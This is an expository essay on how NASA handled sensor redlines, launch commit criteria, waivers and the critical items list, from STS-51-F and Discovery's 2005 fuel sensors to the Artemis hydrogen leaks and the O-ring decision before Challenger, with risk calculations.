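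Engineers use other filters along with the vote. The Shuttle's engine computers ignored temperature readings too extreme to be real, much as the Saturn V's computer had rejected an impossible change in pitch on Apollo 12. The Shuttle's computers also required three consecutive readings above the redline, a second apart. Neither filter helps against a sensor that drifts slowly upward, because its readings stay believable after they pass the limit.

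### Inhibiting a redline on STS-51-F

That kind of drift shut down an engine during the launch of STS-51-F on 29 July 1985, 17 days after its pad abort. Each main engine had two sensors measuring the temperature of the gas leaving the turbine of its high-pressure fuel pump. They were very thin platinum wires whose electrical resistance rose with temperature. If the pump overheated, the engine's computer was supposed to shut the engine down before it exploded.

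One of the two sensors on the center engine failed 3 minutes 31 seconds into the flight. The computer rejected its reading as bad, which left only one sensor to trigger the redline. Two minutes and 12 seconds later, that sensor's reading drifted above the limit, but not far enough for the computer to reject it, and the computer shut the engine down. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) gives the evidence that the pump was healthy. An overheating pump would have drawn more oxidizer through a control valve, but the valve had not moved, and the engine's discharge pressures were normal.

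The Shuttle's system then automatically inhibited the temperature limits, or redlines, on the two remaining engines. Inhibiting a redline, also called masking it, leaves the sensor working but prevents its reading from triggering a shutdown. Designers had decided in advance that a false alarm on another engine was the greater danger just after one had stopped.

Flight controllers changed the setting twice more. Seven minutes into the flight, Challenger was high and fast enough to land in Europe on one engine, so a second shutdown had become survivable. Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, had the limits switched back on. About a minute later, Challenger passed the point at which it could lose another engine and still dispose of its fuel tank safely, so it now needed both engines to reach orbit. Five seconds after that, a sensor failed on engine 3, and the reading from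 the engine's other sensor began to climb toward the redline.

Howard called for the limits to be inhibited. The flight director repeated her instruction, the astronaut who spoke to the crew radioed it up, and the engines kept running until Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned. When she made the call, three of the six temperature sensors had failed and the other engine readings looked good, so a fourth alarm was much more likely to be false than the first had been. Inhibiting the limits still meant relying on a person to notice a real overheating in time. Tom Holloway, who ran the flight directors' office, said it was hard to know whether the sensor would actually have shut engine 3 down, but that the call could have saved the Shuttle.

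On the pad, a redline protects the crew by shutting down the engines. In flight, a shutdown can itself be dangerous, so whether a redline helps depends on the Shuttle's altitude and how many engines are still running. Howard could override the redline within seconds because the team had worked through these cases beforehand. Three days before the launch, they had practiced a center-engine shutdown very like the real one.

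NASA said it would not launch another mission until it understood the shutdown, and it planned to fit newly designed temperature sensors for the next flight, on 24 August. The old sensors had also failed on earlier Shuttle flights, and NASA had kept flying them.

### Three fuel sensors or four

Another set of sensors, four near the bottom of the hydrogen tank and four for the oxygen tank, helped keep the engines from running dry. They backed up the flight computers, which normally shut the engines down when the Shuttle reached the right speed and position. If the hydrogen ran out first, the engine pumps could speed up until an engine caught fire or exploded.

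Each sensor read "wet" when liquid covered it and "dry" when it did not. Near the end of the climb, the computers began to check the sensors, and two dry readings out of four shut down all the engines. The system could tolerate two sensors stuck on "wet" but not three. A sensor with a broken wire also read "wet", just as it would in a full tank. Before launch, the ground team sent a test signal that simulated a dry tank, and a healthy sensor circuit switched to "dry".

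NASA's original launch commit criterion required three of the four engine cut-off sensors in each tank to work. After the Challenger accident, NASA required all four because a failure in one upstream electronic box could have disabled two sensors at once (Harwood, 2005, *Engine Cut-Off Sensor Background*). Technicians removed this vulnerability from the Shuttle Discovery during its last overhaul before 2005, but the four-sensor criterion stayed. NASA could have reconsidered it then, when no launch depended on the decision.

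On 13 July 2005, Discovery was about to make the first Shuttle flight since the loss of Columbia when one hydrogen sensor failed the dry-tank test. The criterion required launch director Michael Leinbach to scrub. Two sensors had already malfunctioned during a fueling test in April. Engineers had replaced the electronics and wiring and seen no problems in a May test, but they had not found the cause.

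Ransom (2012), in *STS-114*, describes why the fault was hard to find. It appeared only when the tank held liquid hydrogen, at −423 °F. The manufacturer had tested the sensors in liquid nitrogen, which is about 100 degrees warmer and much safer to handle. Engineers could fill the real tank only a limited number of times before it wore out, and they could not examine it after flight because every tank burned up on reentry. After more than 160 tests, they still had no explanation.

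The management team decided to try again on 26 July and to launch with three working hydrogen sensors if the fourth was sensor 2 or 4 and failed in the way the team expected. Engineers had swapped the wiring of those two sensors so that a repeat failure would help show where the fault lay. Wayne Hale, the deputy program manager, insisted in *Shuttle Discovery May Launch Even if Sensor Glitch Recurs* that the launch criteria had not changed and that this was "a deviation". Under the definitions in NASA's software handbook it would have been a waiver, since the requirement had been in force for years. Either way, Hale was right that the criteria had not changed, because the four-sensor requirement would still apply to the next flight.

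The case for the exception was mostly that several failures would have to happen together to cause harm. The retired engineer who had designed the electronics told the team that he had included a fourth sensor so that one could fail on the ground. The loss of sensors would matter in flight only if more of them failed and a hydrogen leak also drained the tank early. If each sensor independently has a 1 percent chance of sticking on "wet", the chance that at least three of four do so is about 4 in a million. With one already stuck, the chance that at least two of the other three also stick is about 300 in a million. That is 75 times higher but still small, even before accounting for the chance of a leak.

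All four sensors worked on 26 July, so the team launched Discovery without using the exception. Sensors failed again in 2006, forcing the team to scrub a launch attempt for STS-115. Program managers added new wiring and better monitoring, and they relaxed the criterion while the cause was still unknown. The safe flights that followed were weak evidence that this was safe, because the backup would have mattered only on a flight that was about to run out of fuel.

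In December 2007, engineers fueled another Shuttle with extra instruments attached. These sent a pulse down each wire and timed its reflection to locate any break. During this one test, sensor 1 stuck on "wet" and sensors 2 and 3 behaved erratically. Ransom reports that the breaks were in the connector that carried the wires through the tank wall. Its pins lost contact with their sockets in the cold. Technicians soldered the pins to the sockets, and the modified connector passed tests at launch temperatures, pressures and vibration.

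The discovery undercut part of the argument from 2005. The team had treated the failures as independent partly because sensors 1 and 2 used different connectors from sensors 3 and 4, and each sensor had its own circuit in the electronics box. But the tank-wall connector, in a different part of the signal path, could disable several sensors together, which makes the 300-in-a-million figure far too optimistic. Limiting the exception to two sensors was still a sensible precaution, because a failure in any other pattern would have shown the team that it had misunderstood the fault.

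### Artemis I's engine sensor and hydrogen leaks

NASA's Moon rocket, the SLS, also uses a ground launch sequencer, which hands control to the rocket's own computers 33 seconds before liftoff. If anything stops the count after that, the team has to scrub the launch attempt, according to Astronomy's *Artemis 2 wet dress rehearsal*.

The first attempt to launch the uncrewed Artemis I mission was on 29 August 2022. During fueling, cold hydrogen flows through the engines so that they do not start warm. The team scrubbed the launch after a sensor indicated that engine 3 had not chilled enough. Engineers compared the reading with other temperatures and pressures and concluded that hydrogen had been flowing properly and the sensor was wrong. For the next attempt, they decided to rely on the other data and start chilling earlier, which also gave some protection if they were mistaken. Their reasoning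 about the sensor resembles the case made after STS-51-F, where other readings showed that the suspect pump was healthy.

A hydrogen leak stopped that second attempt in September. It came from a fitting on the umbilical, the ground connection that supplies the rocket until launch. The fitting has to seal tightly at −423 °F and then separate instantly. NASA replaced seals and changed the loading procedure, varying the flow so the seals could warm slightly and settle back into place. Artemis I launched in November, with other exceptions that a later section covers.

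Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026) reports that NASA also adopted a new hydrogen limit of 16 percent after Artemis I. The limit applies to the concentration of leaked gas in the cavity around the fitting. Aerospace America quoted the launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, as saying that an outside test agency had introduced hydrogen to find out when it would ignite and that "at 16% you could not".

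The test is the right kind of evidence because it addressed the danger directly and NASA had the results before the next launch campaign. But hydrogen can burn in ordinary air at about 4 percent, so the higher figure depends on conditions inside the cavity, where there may be much less oxygen. Gas that escapes the cavity is no longer under those conditions. The lack of ignition at 16 percent also does not show how much margin remains. To judge the limit, a reviewer would want to know the concentration at which the gas did ignite and how closely the test reproduced a leaking umbilical on the pad.

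A leak exceeded the limit twice on 2 February 2026, while NASA was fueling the rocket for a practice countdown before Artemis II, the rocket's first crewed flight. The team stopped the flow each time. Letting the equipment warm up and trying again, a procedure from Artemis I, reduced the leak enough to fill the tank. AmericaSpace's *What Happened at Artemis-2 Wet Dress Rehearsal, and What is Next* (2026) gives a range of 12 to 14 percent for the leak while the team was managing it. When the tank came up to flight pressure, the concentration jumped, and the sequencer ended the countdown 5 minutes 15 seconds before the simulated liftoff.

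John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said the leak had surprised the team after all the tests since Artemis I, and that small-scale tests cannot easily reproduce a fully assembled rocket. NASA had met a similar problem in 1990, when leaks grounded the Shuttle fleet for months. The supplier had tested its seals in liquid nitrogen, whose molecules are larger than hydrogen's, so the seals passed but then leaked on the pad. Fifteen years later, NASA was still relying on nitrogen tests for the fuel sensors.

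The team did not ask for a higher limit. Technicians replaced two seals and partly filled the tank on 12 February to check them, though a fault in the ground equipment reduced the flow of hydrogen. Dunn (2026) reported in *NASA pushes for March lunar mission after fixing dangerous hydrogen leak* on 20 February, after a second rehearsal, that NASA had fixed the leak. Any exception that works can become routine, including managing a leak at 12 to 14 percent. The automatic stop prevented the team from treating the rise during pressurization the same way.

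## The Shuttle's critical items list

The fuel sensors were one part of a much larger problem. NASA's critical items list recorded thousands of parts whose failure could destroy the Shuttle, and each entry needed a waiver. Before the Challenger accident, NASA did not formally rank the most serious entries or add up their risks, so a manager could approve every waiver without learning how dangerous the Shuttle was.

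After the accident, the Presidential Commission asked for an outside audit of this system. A National Research Council committee that included engineers, a statistician and a former astronaut did the audit and reported its findings in *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988).

### From a failed part to a waiver

Engineers found critical items through failure modes and effects analysis, a method of working out what happens to a system when one part fails. The contractor for each major element, such as the main engines, divided that element into functional units and listed the ways each unit could fail. Engineers then assigned each failure a criticality category based on its worst possible effect on the crew, the vehicle and the mission.

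| Category | Worst outcome | Does the part have a backup? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or vehicle | No |
| 1R | Loss of life or vehicle, if the backups fail too | Yes |
| 2 | Loss of the mission | No |
| 2R | Loss of the mission, if the backups fail too | Yes |
| 3 | Anything less serious | Either |

A sheet from 1982, for example, covers a structural break in the struts of the main landing gear. A break would do no harm in orbit, but if a strut broke on landing, the Shuttle would probably be lost. Nothing could take over from a broken strut, so the engineers put it in category 1.

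With some exceptions, the Shuttle program required every flight subsystem to be at least fail-safe, or able to survive one failure without endangering the crew. A category 1 part broke this requirement by definition. A part with a backup could also be on the list if a single event could disable both, or if the crew could not readily tell that one had failed. The stuck fuel sensors show why it matters whether the crew can detect a failure.

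NASA was supposed to redesign such a part or otherwise correct the problem. If that was not feasible, the project requested a waiver and submitted a retention rationale. The request went first to a board for that element of the Shuttle, then to the program's main control board, and finally to NASA Headquarters.

Engineers did not apply the method to software or to the Shuttle's primary structure, and they did not treat human error as a cause of failure. They also considered failures mostly one at a time, so two failures in different systems that were each tolerable alone could combine into a disaster that no one had listed.

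### The case for keeping the booster joint

A retention rationale drew on the part's design, tests, inspections, failure history and operational use. For the landing gear, engineers cited the loads the struts could carry, fatigue tests and inspections between flights. They also disclosed that a nut had failed during drop tests and that they had redesigned it in steel.

The rationale for the booster's field joints was less candid. Each booster consisted of steel segments that technicians joined at the launch site, or "in the field". Each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping, with the second as a backup to the first. The National Research Council found that the December 1982 rationale left out much of the unfavorable evidence.

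| Subject | Evidence cited | Evidence left out |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1,076 successful tests of joints on the Titan III rocket | Differences in insulation and in the gas pressure on the O-rings |
| Tests | No leaks in eight ground firings | A failure in a burst test of the Shuttle's motor |
| Failure history | No failures in 18 motors | Eroded O-rings on Titan III |
| Operational use | No leaks in five Shuttle flights | Eroded O-rings on the second Shuttle flight |

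Inspection could not make up for this gap, because technicians tested the motors for hidden flaws at the factory but not again after the boosters were assembled.

The rationale listed some of the favorable evidence twice, since the 18 motors were apparently the eight from the ground firings and the ten from the five flights. Eighteen successes are also a small sample. If each motor had a 1-in-20 chance of failing, there would still be about a 40 percent chance of 18 successes in a row, and a Shuttle with two such boosters would face nearly a 10 percent chance of a failure on every flight. Only the Titan tests offered a large sample, so the argument depended on how closely the Shuttle joint resembled the Titan joint, and the rationale did not discuss their differences.

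### The 1983 waiver

Until December 1982, the joint was in category 1R because engineers counted the second O-ring as a backup. NASA then moved it to category 1, a stricter classification, because engineers had learned that pressure inside the motor could bend the joint at ignition and keep the second ring from sealing. NASA had now acknowledged that the joint failed the fail-safe requirement, so it had to redesign the joint or waive the requirement.

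NASA chose the waiver. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, program manager Glynn Lunney approved the new category after some offices at Johnson Space Center had agreed in writing and he had spoken by telephone with Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project. Lunney did not convene the control board. He signed the waiver request, and L. Michael Weeks approved it on 28 March 1983. A week later, Challenger made its first flight. (This waiver was separate from the launch constraint that NASA placed on the joint in 1985.)

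A meeting would have let people from outside the booster project question the evidence, though it might not have changed the decision. After the accident, members of the Council's committee sat in on waiver reviews and saw boards discuss each item at length but never formally vote on it. If nobody left with a task, the waiver was approved and the approval appeared in the minutes.

The more lasting weakness was that nobody updated the rationale as the evidence changed. O-rings suffered more damage on later flights, but the rationale did not include it. Many of the people the committee interviewed seemed to regard such updates as routine bookkeeping, although managers relied on these documents when they granted waivers.

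### Counting the items and the waivers

Before the Challenger accident, the list had 2,369 items in categories 1 and 1R. NASA then ordered a complete review, and by November 1987 it estimated the number at 4,686. The number rose because the rules had changed, not because the Shuttle had become more dangerous. Engineers now analyzed each component separately, even identical ones, and included pressure vessels for the first time. In the main engines' pumps and turbines, the count rose from 8 to 67.

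Waivers are harder to count. The National Research Council wrote that NASA was waiving all the category 1 and 1R items. But *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* cites a Florida Today count of only 1,672 waivers for critical systems at Columbia's last launch, which the newspaper said was twice the number at Challenger's. That implies about 840 waivers in 1986, barely a third of the number of items. One waiver may have covered several items, or the newspaper may have counted only certain kinds of waiver. The apparent doubling is also weak evidence that NASA had become more lenient, because the new rules alone had doubled the number of items.

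Shortly after the Columbia accident, a member of the board investigating it told TIME that the waivers made "a pretty deep stack", but added that many were legitimate. NASA later cut the list. Deleting obsolete waivers does not by itself make the Shuttle safer, but it makes dangerous ones easier to find. Wayne Hale, the deputy program manager, said the cuts had removed clutter and outdated paperwork and would keep managers' attention on the real problems.

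### How small risks add up

Suppose the list has 3,000 items, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Shuttle on any flight. A manager who considers any one of them could reasonably approve it. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one happens on a given flight is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 330. Over the 135 flights that the Shuttle made, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.997¹³⁵, or about 33 percent. Every individual approval would have been defensible, yet nobody would have decided whether a one-in-three chance of losing a crew was acceptable.

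Real risks are also spread unevenly. Suppose that ten of the 3,000 items each have a 1-in-2,000 chance of causing disaster and the others stay at one in a million. The total risk rises to about 1 in 125, and the ten items account for more than 60 percent of it. Fixing those ten would reduce the crew's risk more than fixing all the rest, but a manager could not identify them from the category 1 label. The National Research Council described the same pattern in nuclear power, where an analysis typically finds several million sequences of events that could melt a reactor's core, and five to ten of them contribute 90 percent of the risk.

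The categories could also make a part look more dangerous than it was, because engineers assumed the worst outcome. Before the Challenger accident, the orbiters had 56 category 1 failures in flight, none of which led to the predicted disaster. That record is still consistent with an average chance of disaster of about 5 percent per failure, which would be a serious risk with more than two such failures per flight. The 56 failures support the view that many items needed less attention, but they don't show which ones.

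### Estimates of the Shuttle's risk

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the overall chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the lowest. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could expect to lose one Shuttle in more than 270 years of daily launches.

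The Shuttle program had two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39 percent. At management's figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The engineers' figure therefore fits the record, while management's is not credible.

Near the end of the program, NASA's safety office used what it had learned from 30 years of flights to estimate the risk at different points in the Shuttle's history. It concluded that the Shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight in 1981, according to a Florida Today article posted on collectSPACE. If the last flights carried the engineers' estimated risk of 1 in 100, the first carried about 1 in 10.

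That early figure may be somewhat high. If the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 successful flights before Challenger's last would have been only 8 percent. But NASA could have been lucky, and a retrospective analysis includes faults that nobody recognized at the time.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) found that the Shuttle's risk tended to change in steps rather than fall steadily with experience, and that it could rise when the program gave up safety margin for performance. A long run of safe flights was therefore a poor guide to the next flight if the vehicle had changed.

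John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle program at the time of the study, said that NASA now understood the real risk but had had no way to know it earlier. Nobody could have calculated a reliable figure for the first flight, but managers still had reason to doubt an estimate of 1 in 100,000, since their own engineers thought the risk was about a thousand times higher.

### Ranking the list

The National Research Council asked NASA to rank the category 1 and 1R items by how likely they were to fail and how likely a failure was to cause the worst outcome. Senior managers could then concentrate on the most dangerous items and leave the others to lower levels of management.

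NASA's managers objected that all these items could be equally catastrophic and so deserved equal attention. But a manager who spent ten minutes on each of the 4,686 items would need 781 hours, or about 20 working weeks. Spending most of that time on the few items likely to kill the crew would protect them better.

NASA partly gave way in April 1987, when its administrator, James Fletcher, told the committee that teams at three centers had evaluated five ranking methods and picked one. Under instructions issued in June, each project manager was to list the 20 items that posed the greatest risk, but the exercise would run alongside preparations for the next flight and might not affect them. The committee doubted that the program took the need for ranking seriously. It also worried that vague descriptions of probability would distort the rankings, which still rested mainly on judgment.

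The Council wanted NASA to go further and adopt probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood of each sequence of events that could lead to a disaster and combines these estimates into an overall risk. NASA employees told the committee that the agency had decided against such calculations early in the Apollo program. Caution was reasonable because a precise number can mislead people, as the 1-in-100,000 estimate did. The Council accepted that numbers should not replace engineering judgment, but it wanted estimates that drew on test data and partial failures and included their own uncertainty. If the range of uncertainty included both safe and unsafe levels of risk, NASA would need more tests, because asking the same experts again would add no information.

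NASA tried the method on two Shuttle systems and planned to compare the results with those of the existing analysis. The Council warned against judging it only by whether it found new problems. A calculation that found nothing new could still have shown managers which known problem mattered most.

The changes NASA was making showed the need for such a guide. By 1987, it had decided on 159 changes to make before the next flight, most to address concerns that predated the accident. Few of the changes had come from the critical items list or the related hazard analyses. Those analyses were the original source of one of the 23 changes to the main engines and four of the 48 to the orbiter.

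Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) still described the process of compiling the list as "static" and "qualitative". By then, NASA was using probabilistic models to study particular Shuttle problems and possible upgrades, but the software that ran them was still in development.

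## Waivers of the O-ring constraint before Challenger

After the 1983 waiver, NASA flew the boosters' field joints without formally counting on a backup seal, which left the readiness review before each flight as the main safeguard. Engineers were to report new damage at the review, and managers were to decide whether the shuttle should still fly. From the start of 1984 until Challenger's last launch, hot gas reached seals in the boosters on 12 of 15 flights, and managers cleared the next flight every time.

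### Four levels of review

NASA numbered its review levels from the top, so a readiness review began at Level IV and ended at Level I.

| Level | Who was responsible | What went upward |
|---|---|---|
| IV | The contractors; for the booster motors, Morton Thiokol in Utah | Written certification that the hardware was ready |
| III | Project managers at NASA centers; for the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama | The project's endorsement, with the problems it thought worth raising |
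| II | The Shuttle program manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston; in 1986, Arnold Aldrich | Certification covering every part of the Shuttle |
| I | The Associate Administrator for Space Flight at NASA Headquarters; in 1986, Jesse Moore | The final finding that the Shuttle was ready, apart from listed open work |

Marshall had extra steps within Level III. Thiokol presented to Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor. Wear's group then presented to Mulloy, and Mulloy presented to the office that ran all of Marshall's Shuttle projects. The center's director also heard a presentation. At each step, someone decided what the next audience needed to know.

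In February 1985, after a flight on which gas had blown past two field-joint seals, Thiokol prepared its most detailed analysis yet. Mulloy took an 18-page version to the projects office, including a warning that cold weather made such leaks more likely. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the Level I review received one chart, which listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and did not mention temperature. That rationale relied on the backup seal, which NASA had officially stopped counting as redundant more than two years earlier.

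Moore could not have read every contractor's analysis, so somebody had to summarize them, but the people who did so were defending their own hardware. A separate system should have caught the omission, because projects had to log each flight anomaly and close it through Aldrich's office. After the accident, Aldrich found that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so his office had received no reports of it.

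### How erosion became acceptable

Putty in each field joint shielded the two O-rings from the burning propellant. At ignition, the rising pressure should have pushed the primary ring into the gap between the segments and sealed it. The secondary ring behind it was the backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch either ring.

A jet of gas through a hole in the putty could burn a spot on a ring that had already sealed. Gas could also flow past a ring that had not sealed yet. Engineers called this blow-by, and it wore the rubber away much faster. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described it as a race between the ring's erosion and its sealing.

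Gas first damaged an O-ring in flight on STS-2 in November 1981, eroding a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inch. This remained the deepest erosion found in any field joint on a recovered booster. Nobody raised it at the next flight's Level I review or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system. Reviewers discussed erosion only after another field joint eroded in February 1984, and by then engineers had a figure for how much erosion a joint could withstand.

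| Review for | Damage on recent flights | Case for flying |
|---|---|---|
| STS-3, March 1982 | 0.053 inch on a primary ring | None, because nobody raised the damage |
| STS-41-C, March 1984 | A field joint and a nozzle joint eroded | Erosion could not exceed 0.090 inch, and a ring cut by 0.095 inch had sealed in a laboratory |
| STS-51-E, February 1985 | Blow-by in two field joints, and heat on a secondary ring for the first time | Brief exposure to the gas, and the backup ring |
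| STS-51-F, July 1985 | 0.171 inch on a nozzle joint's primary ring, and 0.032 inch on its secondary | A stronger leak check would reveal a ring that could not seal |

On STS-51-B in 1985, O-ring erosion in the nozzle joint, which connects the nozzle to the rest of the motor, was almost twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inch. By then a newer model had lowered that maximum to 0.070 inch. Mulloy explained that the 0.090 figure applied only if the primary ring sealed. On this flight it never did, so gas kept flowing past it.

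The leak check probably made the erosion worse. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped gas between the two rings to see whether they held. At low pressure, the putty could hide a leak in the primary ring, so NASA raised the pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to as much as 200. The higher pressure tested the ring better but also blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas through. Problems in the nozzle joint rose from 12 percent of flights to 56 percent, and then to 88 percent once the check reached 200. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell testified that they had known the check could cause such holes. They accepted more frequent erosion to gain more confidence that each ring could seal.

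The margin also depended on how it was calculated. The 1984 review compared the worst erosion expected, 0.090 inch, with the tested limit of 0.095 inch, which left a margin of about 5 percent. After the accident, Mulloy testified that the margin was a factor of two and a half, because later tests had shown that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal, and the worst erosion seen in a field joint was 0.053 inch. Using the worst erosion seen so far will usually give a larger margin, but it does not allow for a flight worse than all the others.

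Managers also spoke of a "safety factor of three", because the erosion on one flight had gone a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman rejected the term in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*. Engineers build a bridge to carry more than its expected load in case of unexpected weight or weak material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design is faulty and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the engineers had misunderstood the joint, and they could not use the depth of the erosion to work out how safe the next flight would be.

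A tested limit needs a model that predicts what happens next, and the 1985 erosion had just shown that the model in use did not. This weakens a possible objection, that engineers often learn to accept unexpected results and that a tested limit is better than none.

### Placing and lifting the constraint

Thiokol found the damage to the nozzle joint of STS-51-B on 25 June 1985. Boisjoly wrote to his vice president that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. Marshall entered a launch constraint in its problem-tracking system on 10 July, eight days after the Level I review for the next flight. Mulloy, who had imposed the constraint, waived it for that flight and each of the next five.

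Mulloy used the constraint as a reminder, not as a block on launching. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that it required his project to show at each review that the latest O-ring damage was within the project's past experience. Someone in Wear's office initialled the record each time. A handwritten note on the last page read "constraint can be lifted by project manager", so the manager who imposed the constraint could also lift it without asking anyone above him.

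The constraint also covered only one of the two joints, and arguably the wrong one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joint too, since the failed prediction cast doubt on the analysis of both. He answered that a damaged secondary ring was a new and more serious event, and that the field joints already had the stronger leak check. Yet that August Thiokol itself had said the field joint posed the greatest potential risk, because its secondary ring might lose contact with the metal.

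Even with the stronger leak check, gas reached nozzle seals again on five of the six flights for which Mulloy lifted the constraint. None of those flights repeated the erosion of a secondary ring, which is some evidence that the check helped.

A paperwork error then removed the constraint. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to help close problems that had been open for six months or more. Russell listed 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems. When later asked why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's motor project, sent the request to NASA but noted that a full solution was some time away.

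Mulloy and Wear said they had rejected the request. But the staff who ran the tracking system recorded Thiokol's closure on 18 December and entered the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. For Challenger's last flight, the quality office therefore did not remind the reviewers of an open constraint, and nobody signed a waiver, which would have left a record as the six earlier ones had.

### The night of 27 January

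When managers scrubbed Challenger's launch on 27 January, the forecast for the next morning was about 26°F. The coldest earlier launch was STS-51-C in January 1985, with joints at 53°F. On that flight, blow-by had blackened the grease between the O-rings over wide arcs. Engineers in Utah thought launching at the forecast temperature would be dangerous. McDonald, who was at Kennedy, asked them to prepare a recommendation and make it an engineering decision.

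They worried mainly that a cold ring would seal too slowly. As the joint bent at ignition, a ring had to spring outward quickly enough to keep touching the metal. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F kept contact as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after 10 minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Russell had told Marshall in August that the secondary ring would seal reliably only during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. If cold made the primary ring slow to seal, the gas might reach the secondary ring too late for it to help.

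The first call began at 5:45 p.m. Thiokol thought the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay and suggested warning Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed study, and did not pass them to Level II.

The main teleconference started at about 8:45. The engineers in Utah presented their charts, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against that advice.

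Mulloy objected that there was no launch commit criterion for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch. He said the Shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing criteria and might not be able to launch until April with a 53°F limit. He had reason to dislike the improvised limit, which was just the temperature of the coldest flight so far. That flight was badly damaged, but gas had also blown past seals on a flight at 75°F. However, all 24 successes had been at 53°F or warmer, so they offered no support for launching at 26°F, and neither did the lack of a temperature criterion.

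George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by maintaining its objection. At about 10:30, Kilminster asked for a few minutes off the call.

The break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for waiting, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened joints. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, then said that managers had to decide, and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat". Four managers made the final decision, and Boisjoly said they did not poll the engineers. Kilminster returned to the line and recommended launching, saying that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive. Thiokol argued that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion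 seen, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary did not seal.

Lund later said that he was used to proving to Marshall that a motor was ready, but that night he had tried to prove that it would fail and could not. The lightning rules now guard against this reversal of the burden of proof by requiring clear evidence that no limit is violated. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy thought the questioning was normal. Both may be right about the tone, but a contractor can still feel the burden shift when its customer rejects a recommendation to wait.

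McDonald kept arguing at Kennedy after the call, but the decision stood. Around midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships and ice on the pad, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, Moore, launch director Gene Thomas and Kennedy's director all said they had not known of Thiokol's objections. William Lucas, Marshall's director, knew that some people at Thiokol had wanted to wait, but Mulloy and Reinartz told him at 5 a.m. that everyone now agreed. Nobody had invited a safety or quality representative to the teleconference.

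The written temperature requirement that Mulloy cited applied to the propellant, whose average temperature had to be at least 40°F. He put it at about 55°F. McDonald called this reading of the rule "asinine", because several hours of extreme cold would barely cool the huge mass of propellant but would cool the thin joints. There was no temperature limit for the joints or the boosters' surfaces. An ice crew measured about 25°F on the left booster and 8°F near the bottom of the right one, the booster that failed, but did not report the readings because no criterion applied. Mulloy told Aldrich that the weather where the recovery ships were waiting breached one criterion, but it was advisory, and Aldrich could proceed after discussing it. Mulloy testified that the joint's temperature had required no waiver.

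### What the temperature record could show

The managers looked at flights whose field joints had suffered damage, and saw no pattern. There were seven, with joints at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, so damage appeared to occur in warm and cold weather alike. They left out the undamaged flights, which are just as informative. All 16 of those had joints at 66°F or warmer. (Recovery teams lost the boosters from one other flight at sea.)

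Putting the two groups together gives a very different picture.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Field joints damaged on |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or colder | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or warmer | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is 35/8,855, or about 1 in 250. This overstates the evidence for a temperature effect a little, because the dividing line between cold and warm flights comes from the same data. The stronger leak check might also explain part of the pattern, since all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it for field joints. But of the 15 flights after that change, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the 11 warm ones did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 percent.

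A logistic regression turns the same record into a probability for any temperature. Fitted to the 23 flights, it gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 14.45 − 0.224*t*,

where *t* is the joint temperature in °F and *p* is the chance that gas damages at least one field joint. The estimate is 9 percent at 75°F and 73 percent at 60°F. At 31°F, the temperature that the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident lists for Challenger's joints that morning, it is above 99.9 percent.

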